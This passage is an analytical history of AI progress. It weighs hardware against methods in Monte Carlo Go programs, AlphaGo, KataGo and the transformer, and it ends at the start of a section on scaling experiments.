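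The best-known selection rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). They adapted it from the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. In its usual form for games, the program selects the move with the highest value of

W/n + C × √(ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is the number of those that the player to move won, N is the number of simulations from the position, and C is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves that the program has seldom tried, whose win rates are still uncertain.

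Suppose Black can play A, B or C, the constant is 1, and the program has run ten simulations. The table shows each move's wins and visits, followed by its score:

| Simulations so far | A | B | C | Next choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4/5, 1.48 | 2/3, 1.54 | 1/2, 1.57 | C | Black loses |
| 11 | 4/5, 1.49 | 2/3, 1.56 | 1/3, 1.23 | B | Black loses |
| 12 | 4/5, 1.50 | 2/4, 1.29 | 1/3, 1.24 | A | |

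The twelfth simulation goes through B, which is already in the tree, so the program applies the formula from White's side. Say White has two replies and the program has tried each once. White lost after the first and won after the second. The two replies have equal bonuses, so the program selects the second, adds the position that follows it and plays a random game, which White wins. B's record falls to two wins in four, and the search returns to A.

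As simulations accumulate, White's best reply gets a growing share of B's visits, so B's average approaches its minimax value. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing a wrong move at the top of the tree shrinks towards zero. In their tests on artificial game trees, simulation without selection levelled off at a substantial error rate, so extra computing power alone would not have fixed it. UCT found the right move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta search.

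### From random games to a search tree

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) described Gobble, a 9 × 9 program with almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. It played at about 25 kyu, better than a human novice. To reduce the number of simulations it needed, Gobble scored each move by the average result of all the random games that included it, no matter how late the move was played. Brügmann saw that a program could instead record how well a move did after particular sequences of earlier moves, and that with long enough sequences this would become a full tree search.

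Brügmann postponed that idea because it needed too many games. If scores vary by 100 points, estimating a move's value to within one point takes about 10,000 games. Several hundred games took about a minute on Brügmann's 286 PC and a few seconds on an IBM workstation. Computing power was a constraint in 1993, but so was lack of interest. *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (Coulom, 2009) lists Gobble as "not taken seriously".

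Ten years later, the 2 GHz computers used for Bouzy and Helmstetter's *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* (2003) played 7,000 to 10,000 random 9 × 9 games a second. Their program Oleg did 12.7 points better with 10,000 games per move than with 1,000. Another tenfold increase added only 3.2 points. Oleg and its sister program Olga both lost by an average of more than 30 points to GNU Go, a free program that relied on hand-written knowledge.

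Bouzy and Helmstetter also tried a tree two moves deep, which made both programs slightly worse even though Olga now took two hours per game instead of ten minutes. One explanation they offered was that minimax magnifies random errors, because the move with the highest estimate often ranks first only because its estimate is too high by chance. With eleven equally good moves and a typical error of one point in each estimate, the highest estimate is too high by 1.58 points on average. The next level of the tree adds an error in the opposite direction.

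Coulom's program Crazy Stone dealt with this problem in 2006. It gave most simulations to moves likely to be the best but never ruled out the others. When passing values up the tree, it used something close to the average while there were few simulations, and moved towards the value of the best move as they accumulated. Coulom found that after 128 simulations, taking the maximum gave a typical error of 41.7 points, against 6.4 for the average and 5.3 for Crazy Stone's mixture. The maximum became more accurate than the average only after more than 32,000 simulations.

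Crazy Stone won the 9 × 9 event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and GNU Go won on the full board, according to *AlphaGo*, a University of Alberta course page on computer Go. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (Wang and Gelly, 2007) describes MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. From August 2006, MoGo ranked first among 142 programs on a 9 × 9 internet server.

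### What more simulations bought

Crazy Stone played about 17,000 random games a second on an AMD Athlon 3400+, an ordinary PC processor. It won 25% of its games against GNU Go with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. MoGo, using purely random simulations, won 26% with five seconds per move, 42% with twenty and 52% with sixty.

The Elo scale makes these gains easier to compare. It rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games. MoGo gained about 190 points from twelve times as much thinking time, or roughly 50 points per doubling. Crazy Stone gained about 45 per doubling. Wang and Gelly also got 100 points from using four processors instead of one, again 50 per doubling.

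Changes to the method had larger effects. Wang and Gelly made MoGo's simulations less random by adding a few simple patterns for replying near the opponent's last move. With 70,000 simulations per move, its win rate against GNU Go rose from 41% to 80%, a gain of about 300 Elo points. At 50 points per doubling of computing power, matching this gain with hardware alone would have taken around sixty times as much, or somewhat less if the patterns slowed the simulations down.

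Gelly and Silver describe another large gain from rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which reuses Gobble's shortcut inside the tree. When the program estimates a move's value at a stored position, it also counts simulations in which the move was played later. It relies on these rough averages at first and then shifts to the ordinary ones. With 3,000 simulations per move, RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 24% to 50–60%.

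### The method on older machines

These results allow a rough estimate of how well the method would have played on earlier hardware. Brügmann's workstation played on the order of 100 random games a second. A 500 MHz PC from 1999 could probably have played about 2,000, assuming speed scales with clock rate and the code was as efficient as Bouzy and Helmstetter's.

| Version of MoGo | Simulations per move | Wins against GNU Go | Time per move, 1993 workstation | Time per move, 1999 PC |
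|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT, random simulations | 70,000 | 41% | 12 minutes | 35 seconds |
| UCT with patterns | 70,000 | 80% | 12 minutes | 35 seconds |
| UCT with patterns | 3,000 | 24% | 30 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| UCT with patterns and RAVE | 3,000 | 50–60% | 30 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The original version, with purely random simulations, would have struggled on the 1993 workstation. On the 1999 PC, it would have been a fair match for GNU Go only with more than half a minute per move. With patterns, it would probably have won most of its 9 × 9 games on the 1999 PC. Adding RAVE might have made it competitive even on the 1993 workstation.

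The times are optimistic, because simulations with patterns take longer than random ones. But GNU Go would have slowed down too, from about 22 seconds per game in Coulom's tests to more than half an hour on a machine a hundred times slower. The versions of GNU Go in these tests also date from the 2000s, so a program from 1993 might have been an easier opponent.

### The full board, 2006 to 2014

Coulom wrote in 2006 that searching the whole board as a single tree did not seem reasonable for 19 × 19 Go, but the method soon worked at that size. *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007) reported that patterns learned from only 652 game records brought a Monte Carlo program up to the level of the strongest classical programs.

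According to Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best classical programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By early 2011 Zen, which used Monte Carlo tree search, had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher. The program Fuego beat a top professional on the small board without a handicap in 2009.

Results against professionals on the full board improved more slowly after the first few years. MoGo won with nine handicap stones in 2008, and Crazy Stone won with seven later that year. Zen won with six in 2010. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with four. Schaeffer and colleagues considered this the level of a very strong amateur and noted that progress had slowed in recent years. The opponents differed, and a single win is weak evidence of a program's usual strength, but the server ranks also show rapid early gains.

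Some of the early progress came from bigger machines. Gelly and colleagues mention that MoGo ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer. Parallel simulations are less useful than the same number run one after another, because each starts before the others' results can guide it. But computers kept getting faster while progress slowed, which suggests that much of the early gain came from new techniques such as patterns and RAVE. Top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone handicap and win until AlphaGo added neural networks to the search.

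### Hardware or the selection rule?

The jump in 2006 needed both fast computers and a better way to use them, but the better method probably determined the date. Bouzy and Helmstetter's computers in 2003 ran about half as many simulations per second as Coulom's in 2006. Halving the time for Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, from eight minutes to four cut its win rate against GNU Go only from 32% to 25%, so it would have been a serious opponent on the 2003 machines. Bouzy and Helmstetter's program, Oleg, gained little even from ten times as many simulations.

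The selection formula seems to have mattered less than the general approach. Crazy Stone succeeded with a formula other than UCT, and Gelly and colleagues found that MoGo with RAVE played best with C set to zero, which removes the exploration bonus. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best rule for choosing a single next move. Crazy Stone and MoGo both concentrated simulations on good moves and avoided taking the maximum of a few noisy results.

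Faster computers may still have helped people find the method. Coulom tuned Crazy Stone's backup rule on 1,500 positions, with about 524,000 simulations each, and repeated this several times. Each round would have taken about 13 hours at 17,000 simulations a second, but three months on Brügmann's workstation. Kocsis and Szepesvári derived UCT mathematically, so this argument applies less to it.

Two experiments would make the answer much firmer. One is a match between UCT and plain Monte Carlo evaluation, using the same kind and number of random simulations. Crazy Stone's 61% win rate against Indigo, an older Monte Carlo program by Bouzy, comes closest, but Coulom warned that the two programs differed in many other ways. The other is a match between the 2006 programs, slowed to the speeds of 1993 or 1999, and the best programs of those years, on both board sizes. Old ratings are a poor substitute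 for this match. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading classical programs, that early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

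## AlphaGo: what the method added and what the hardware added

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, had brought Go programs to strong amateur level by 2014, but progress was slowing. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined tree search with convolutional networks like the one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. It also ran on far more hardware than earlier Go programs, so the improvement could have come from either the method or the hardware. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested the program with parts removed and with different amounts of hardware, which helps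 separate the two effects.

### Neural networks for Go before AlphaGo

Researchers had been training neural networks to play Go for two decades before AlphaGo. In 1994 Schraudolph and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by having it play itself on a 9 × 9 board. According to *Nici Schraudolph’s go networks*, an online review of the work, the network learned to beat the program Many Faces of Go at a low setting after about 3,000 games. A plain, fully connected network took 659,000 games to beat a much simpler program. The project then stopped for lack of time.

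In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a network to predict the next move in games between experts. It had two layers, with fifteen kernels in the first, and chose the expert's move about 34% of the time, matching the best methods of the day. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes the network as too weak to play Go at any reasonable level. Sutskever later worked on AlexNet and AlphaGo, so at least one member of the AlphaGo team had tried move prediction seven years earlier.

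Two groups returned to the task in 2014 with much deeper networks. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network for four days on one GTX 780, a gaming card. It predicted 41% to 44% of expert moves, depending on the game collection. Playing its preferred move without search, it won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego, a strong tree-search program. Clark and Storkey wrote that running time was their main limit, since larger networks almost always did better.

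Maddison and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, used 50 graphics cards and twelve layers. Their network was about even with the tree-search program Pachi when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, but won only 11% of the time when Pachi simulated 100,000. They also trained smaller networks on the same positions:

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 kernels each | 37.5% | 3.4% |
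| 3 layers, 128 kernels each | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 kernels each | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 kernels each | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 kernels each | 55.2% | 97.2% |

This is good evidence that network size mattered, because the data stayed the same. The smallest network predicted moves slightly better than Sutskever and Nair's network but hardly ever won. Going from three wide layers to twelve took roughly four times as much arithmetic and added about 530 Elo points, at least against this one opponent. MoGo had gained only about 50 points each time its thinking time doubled.

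However, one of Clark and Storkey's smaller networks predicted only 36.8% of expert moves and still won about 70% of its games against GNU Go. They had deliberately left the previous moves out of its input, because a network given those moves can predict well by choosing a point near them, without learning much about the position. Sutskever and Nair's network relied heavily on this shortcut, and its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves. Clark and Storkey's smaller network took about a day to train on the GTX 780. Cireşan and colleagues put the growth in computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold a decade. At that rate, hardware bought for the same money in 2008 would have needed between two weeks and two months. A laboratory could have waited that long, so better design could have produced a fairly good Go network years earlier.

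Tian and Zhu (2015) described darkforest, a Go program developed at Facebook, in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. They trained its twelve-layer network to predict the next three moves instead of one, which improved its play more than its accuracy at predicting moves. A network of this kind performed well after about two weeks of training on four graphics cards, or about 56 card-days. The best version reached 3 dan on the KGS Go server without search and 5 dan with search, about level with Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest programs apart from AlphaGo.

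### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's networks in three stages:

1. **Learning from people.** A 13-layer *policy network* learned to predict moves from nearly 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on KGS. Its output is a probability for every legal move. The largest reported accuracy was 57%, and the version used in the match scored 55.4%.
2. **Learning from self-play.** A copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 simulations per move.
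3. **Learning to judge positions.** A *value network* learned to predict the winner from a single position.

The third stage needed far more games than people had supplied. Successive positions in a game are almost identical and have the same eventual winner, so a value network trained on the KGS games memorised their results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind used computing power to make up for this shortage of data, having the improved policy network play 30 million more games against itself and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

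AlphaGo's search uses the policy network to decide which moves deserve attention. In each simulation, it selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's probability from the policy network, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total number of simulations from the position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 40% has a bonus of 20, so the search is certain to try it soon. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of 0.05, so the search will probably not try it.

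When AlphaGo's search reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, it averages the value network's output with the result of a quick simulated game, in which a simpler program picks each move in about two millionths of a second. If the value network outputs 0.6 and the simulated game ends in a loss (−1), the position scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2.

The policy network trained only on human games worked better in the search than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a wider range of promising moves. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo mainly by producing training data for the value network.

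### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. All had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics cards:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Policy network and simulated games | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and simulated games | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
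| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Simulated games only | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone scored 1,929 on 32 processors, and Zen 1,888 on eight. A gap of 230 points is worth roughly one amateur dan rank.

Without its neural networks, AlphaGo was much weaker than the Go program Crazy Stone. Adding them raised its Elo rating by 1,433 points on the same machine, although the version without them did not use the machine's graphics cards. Removing only the policy network lowered the full program's rating by 813 points, and removing only the value network lowered it by 474.

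The version of AlphaGo with only a policy network and simulated games was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, about half the complete program's lead. This version needed no self-play, and its design was already public. Clark and Storkey had called combining a network with tree search the most obvious next step, and Maddison and colleagues had built a program that did so. The value network was AlphaGo's main new idea and accounted for the rest of the lead.

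### What more hardware added during play

DeepMind also rated AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move and, on a single machine, 40 parallel search threads:

| Graphics cards | Processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

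The second card added 557 points, far more than any later doubling. One card probably could not evaluate positions fast enough for 40 threads. If so, a single-card version with fewer threads might have done better. AlphaGo gained 278 points between eight cards and 280, or about 54 per doubling. This is close to what MoGo gained from extra thinking time on the small board.

The single-machine version would have been about an even match for Fan Hui, whose rating was 2,908. The version that played him used 176 cards, which raised its rating enough to imply a 79% chance of winning each game. But Fan Hui's place on the programs' scale is based on only ten games against AlphaGo, five formal and five informal, of which AlphaGo won eight. His true rating on that scale could easily be a hundred points higher or lower.

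Faster hardware alone could not have produced the same jump. If Crazy Stone had gained 50 points with each doubling of computing power, running it on 1,920 processors instead of 32 would have raised its rating to about 2,220. At that rate, it would have needed about 600,000 times the computing power of the 32 processors to match single-machine AlphaGo. At the growth rates that Cireşan and colleagues gave, it would have taken two to three decades before the same money bought that much.

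### What the training cost

DeepMind trained the first policy network on 50 graphics cards for three weeks, the self-play version for a day and the value network for a week:

50 × (21 + 1 + 7) = 1,450 card-days

That is about four years on one card, not counting the 30 million games played to train the value network. The second training stage played 1.28 million games in a day while also updating the network. At that speed, the 30 million games would have taken the 50 cards another 23 days. DeepMind also ran the later stages at least twice, since the second round of self-play used a value network from the first.

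The table estimates how well AlphaGo would have played in earlier years if a team had the same budget but could buy only the hardware of the time. It uses Cireşan and colleagues' range for the growth of computing power per euro, and ratings from DeepMind's tests on smaller machines.

| Year of hardware | Training time | Rating during play |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 month | 3,140 |
| 2012 | 4 to 8 months | about 2,890 to 2,940 |
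| 2008 | 2 to 10 years | about 2,180 to 2,890 |

With 2012 hardware, AlphaGo would have been about as strong as Fan Hui. With 2008 hardware, it would have been stronger than the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, even at the low end of the estimated range.

Counting the arithmetic suggests that the training might have been cheaper. The match version of the policy network had about 3.9 million weights in its convolutional layers and applied them at each of the board's 361 points. Training took 340 million steps with 16 positions each. Counting operations as OpenAI did for AlexNet, the total is

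3.9 × 10⁶ × 361 × 2 × 3 × 16 × 340 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The same method gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the value network. With a small addition for the self-play stage, the total is roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 130 times the computation used to train AlexNet. Each of DeepMind's cards averaged about half a trillion operations a second while training the policy network, no faster than the gaming cards used for AlexNet in 2012. Spreading the work over 50 cards was probably inefficient.

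In 2012, 50 cards of the type used for AlexNet could have finished in about a month if a team had used them as efficiently as Krizhevsky and colleagues did. The cards would have cost $25,000 at their launch price, plus the computers to hold them. Many companies and some university groups could have paid for that. The processors Google used to train its cat-detecting network in three days could have done the same arithmetic in about four weeks. Fifty of the older GTX 280 cards, which went on sale in 2008, would have needed about two and a half to four months.

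Experiments would have needed much more computing than the final training. Silver and colleagues report results for seven policy networks with different sizes or inputs. If each took as long to train as the match version, they used over 7,000 card-days in total, or nearly five months on 50 cards. By the price trend, they would have taken between a year and a half and more than three years with 2012 hardware. Maddison and colleagues had already complained that experiments took too much computing for them to check which of their inputs were necessary.

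### Hardware, attention or a better idea?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016 that AlphaGo was less surprising than it seemed. AlphaGo's largest version used far more computing power than any previous Go program. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games and had put perhaps 15 to 20 people on a problem that others tackled alone or in pairs. Brundage noted that two other Go programs, darkforest and an experimental version of Zen, had added neural networks and improved quickly just before the announcement, and that a 2011 extrapolation by the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had missed the date of superhuman play by about a year.

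Brundage particularly emphasized the hardware tests, because AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000 with no change in the algorithm. But over half of that rise came from adding the second graphics card. The tests also started from a program that already had trained networks and a higher rating than Crazy Stone. Brundage's points about effort are stronger. The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, including experts in both Go programs and neural networks, while the darkforest paper has two.

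Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he wrote that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" but still broke the trend in Go. In this view, a system can share nearly all its parts with earlier ones and still perform far better, because the last missing part makes the others useful. The steady accumulation of techniques is then little help in predicting when performance will jump.

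AlphaGo's tests partly support this. The value network added 474 Elo points to a system that already had everything else. But the policy network had added 959 points to a search based only on simulated games, and other groups had already published that step, so anyone following the research in 2015 could have predicted much of the improvement.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that big jumps are likely in fields where few people have tried hard. Very little money had gone into Go programs before DeepMind took an interest, so a well-funded team could quickly find improvements that others had missed. Christiano expected smoother progress in industries where many companies compete and spend heavily.

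They also disagreed about how big the jump was. Christiano first used handicap stones to estimate that AlphaGo's strongest successor was about five years ahead of the earlier trend. Yudkowsky objected that stones might understate differences between very strong players. After recalculating in Elo points, Christiano settled on about ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare in the history of technology, with around five verified examples. By Christiano's own estimate, the series as a whole was therefore unusual, even if the original AlphaGo was not.

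Lack of attention explains why nobody put the known parts together sooner, but a larger team can also produce new ideas. DeepMind's money paid for experiments and for the people who thought of the value network. This makes it hard to separate investment from ideas, and Christiano's argument doesn't depend on separating them.

### AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

In 2017 DeepMind showed that the human games were unnecessary with AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and learned only from games against itself. It merged the policy and value networks into one and dropped the simulated games. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay by Yudkowsky, notes that the program reached superhuman strength after three days of self-play and ran on only four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

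The chips used during play account for only a small part of the total compute. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than 2,000 times the compute used to train the original AlphaGo's networks. AlphaGo Zero was also much stronger, so training without human games does not explain all of the difference. But reaching professional level clearly took much less compute when the system learned from human games.

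Other researchers then cut the cost of learning from scratch. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which passed the strength of Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100 graphics cards. ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 cards of the same type for about two weeks:

| Program | Reported training |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero | 41 TPU-years |
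| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo was therefore about 50 times more efficient than ELF OpenGo. One improvement was to vary the length of its searches. The value part of the network learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy part benefits from longer searches, which find better moves for it to imitate. At the start of training, KataGo searched up to 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. The shorter searches let it finish far more games with the same computing power, and it trained on the positions from the longer ones.

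Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. If a player loses because one corner collapses, the ownership map shows where the loss happened, which the final result does not. Wu found that this sped up learning even after the network had become strong. Some of KataGo's techniques came from Go programs older than AlphaZero, so part of the reduction in computing relied on ideas that were already available.

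KataGo's developers used the more efficient method to make a stronger program, with much more computing power. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had used over 15,000 V100 card-days, compared with 513 for the original comparison. It is unclear how far the savings extend beyond Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for making training more efficient, but warns that the best way to divide computing power may differ between Go and chess.

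KataGo used 513 card-days and AlphaGo used 1,450, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because KataGo's V100s were much faster than the cards of 2015. By the price trend, the training that took KataGo 19 days in 2019 would have taken between one and seven years on 2012 hardware with the same budget. Learning from scratch would therefore have been expensive in 2012 even for a team that knew KataGo's methods. To beat a professional, such a team would still have done better to start with human games.

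### When each constraint mattered

In 2008, both computing power and methods were obstacles to building AlphaGo. Fifty graphics cards could perhaps have trained its networks within a few months, but that estimate assumes a finished design and efficient code. Researchers were not yet using rectified units, and most still had doubts about deep networks. Published networks for Go typically had one hidden layer. More hardware would have helped, but only if someone had thought a much larger network was worth trying.

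By the end of 2012 AlexNet had removed much of that doubt, and a large company could have paid for the training. The games were available too, since the 144,748 KGS games that Tian and Zhu used for training were all played before 2012. Yet two years passed before anyone published a deep network for Go. Lack of attention is the best explanation for that delay. Data and the price of hardware cannot explain it, because the games already existed and Clark and Storkey needed only four days on a gaming card.

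From December 2014 several groups were working on the problem, and they mainly lacked a good way to judge positions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months later. DeepMind's money probably made those months more productive by paying for many experiments at once, but the value network, which AlphaGo used to judge positions, was a new idea as well as a large computation.

A company with Google's resources could have afforded the compute for the final training run about three years before the method succeeded. The lag is shorter if the company also had to pay for the experiments. A group with one graphics card would have needed four years to complete the 1,450 card-days of training, so computing power was still the constraint for such a group in 2015.

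## The transformer, whose advantage grew with scale

The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate English into German and French. Training even the larger version took less than half the computation that went into AlphaGo's networks. At first the transformer was only moderately better than its rivals, but its advantage grew as companies trained it with more compute. The date when researchers could first have built one is therefore a poor guide to when it became important.

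### Recurrent networks and attention

A translation program receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before 2017 the leading programs mostly used recurrent networks, which read one token at a time. At step t, the network combines the new token x with its *hidden state* h from the previous step, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far:

h(t) = F(h(t − 1), x(t))

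In a simple recurrent network, information from early tokens fades quickly. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a memory protected by *gates*. The network learns when to open the gates and change the memory, so it can carry information much further.

Attention lets a network look directly at other tokens instead of relying on a summary. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. For all tokens at once, the formula is

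Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a network is processing "it" in a sentence about a tired cat, and the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "sat" and 0 for "because". The powers of e are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's new description of "it" then comes mostly from "cat".

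Translation programs had used attention since 2014, but nearly always together with a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network. Each layer of its model, the transformer, uses attention to combine information across tokens, then passes each token through a small feed-forward network. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

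### Why the transformer suits graphics cards

A graphics card is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. An LSTM reading a 50-token sentence must take 50 steps in sequence, because each step needs the previous hidden state. A program can use more of the card's capacity by processing many sentences at once, but memory limits how many, especially if they are long. During training, a transformer can process every token of a sentence at once. The program hides the later words of the translation from each position so that the model has to predict the next word instead of copying it.

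Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n tokens, each described by d numbers:

| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic grows with | n × d² | n² × d |
| Steps that must follow one another | n | constant |
| Steps from the first token to the last | n | constant |

The smaller model in "Attention Is All You Need" used d = 512. For a 50-token sentence, the formulas give about 13 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for the attention layer, leaving out constant factors. For a 2,000-token document, attention needs about four times as many operations as recurrence, though they can still run in parallel.

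Two earlier translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had replaced recurrence with convolutions. They could process all positions at once but needed more layers to connect words that were far apart. If graphics cards had made recurrence the main bottleneck, that would help explain why several groups tried to remove it at about the same time. This fits Hooker's argument that methods succeed partly because they suit the available hardware.

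### Could the transformer have come earlier?

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight P100 graphics cards. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. They measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The results for English to German were:

| Model | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
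|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, one network | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, several networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The results for English to French were less clear. The smaller transformer scored 38.1, below several older single networks. Vaswani and colleagues first reported 41.0 for the larger transformer, just below the 41.3 of the best combination of older networks, and later raised the figure to 41.8. In 2017 the transformer translated somewhat better than older networks and took less computing power to train.

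The hardware for a single training run had been affordable for about five years. Each of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet averaged about half a trillion operations a second. At that speed, eight of them would have taken about ten days to train the smaller transformer and nine or ten weeks to train the larger one. The eight cards would have cost about $4,000 at their 2010 launch price. Each had only 3 GB of memory, but a programmer could have worked around that by using smaller batches of text.

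Several of the ideas were much newer than the hardware. Attention for translation dates from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and layer normalisation, which keeps signals at a stable size, from 2016. The transformer used all three, along with standard translation data released in 2014, which had 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French. A team that had thought of dropping recurrence might have built something similar in 2015 or 2016, but a working transformer in 2012 would have required several inventions at once.

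Experiments would also have been much slower on older hardware. Niki Parmar, one of the team, tested what the paper calls "countless model variants". A hundred runs of the smaller model would have taken 50 days on the 2017 machine. Hardware bought with the same budget in 2012 would have needed between sixteen months and more than four years, based on Cireşan and colleagues' range for price trends. Two other team members spent a long time writing new software, which they credited with "massively accelerating our research". So the price of the final run did not determine the date of the transformer, although the price of experiments may have affected it.

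### A gain that depends on compute

Gundlach and colleagues define a method's compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), though researchers often give it as a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). A method that halves the compute needed for every training run has f(C) = 2 for all C. If f(C) rises with C, the method is a *scale-dependent innovation*, and a small experiment understates its value for a large run.

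Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first looked for the gain in individual techniques. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance:

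| Modern component | Replaced by | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary coding of word positions | Sine waves, as in 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Current schedule for step sizes | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

If the gains from the separate tests multiplied, going from an LSTM to a modern transformer would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the car it was built for, so the swap would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

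Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained. They therefore tested whether some gains grow with compute.

### The scaling experiment

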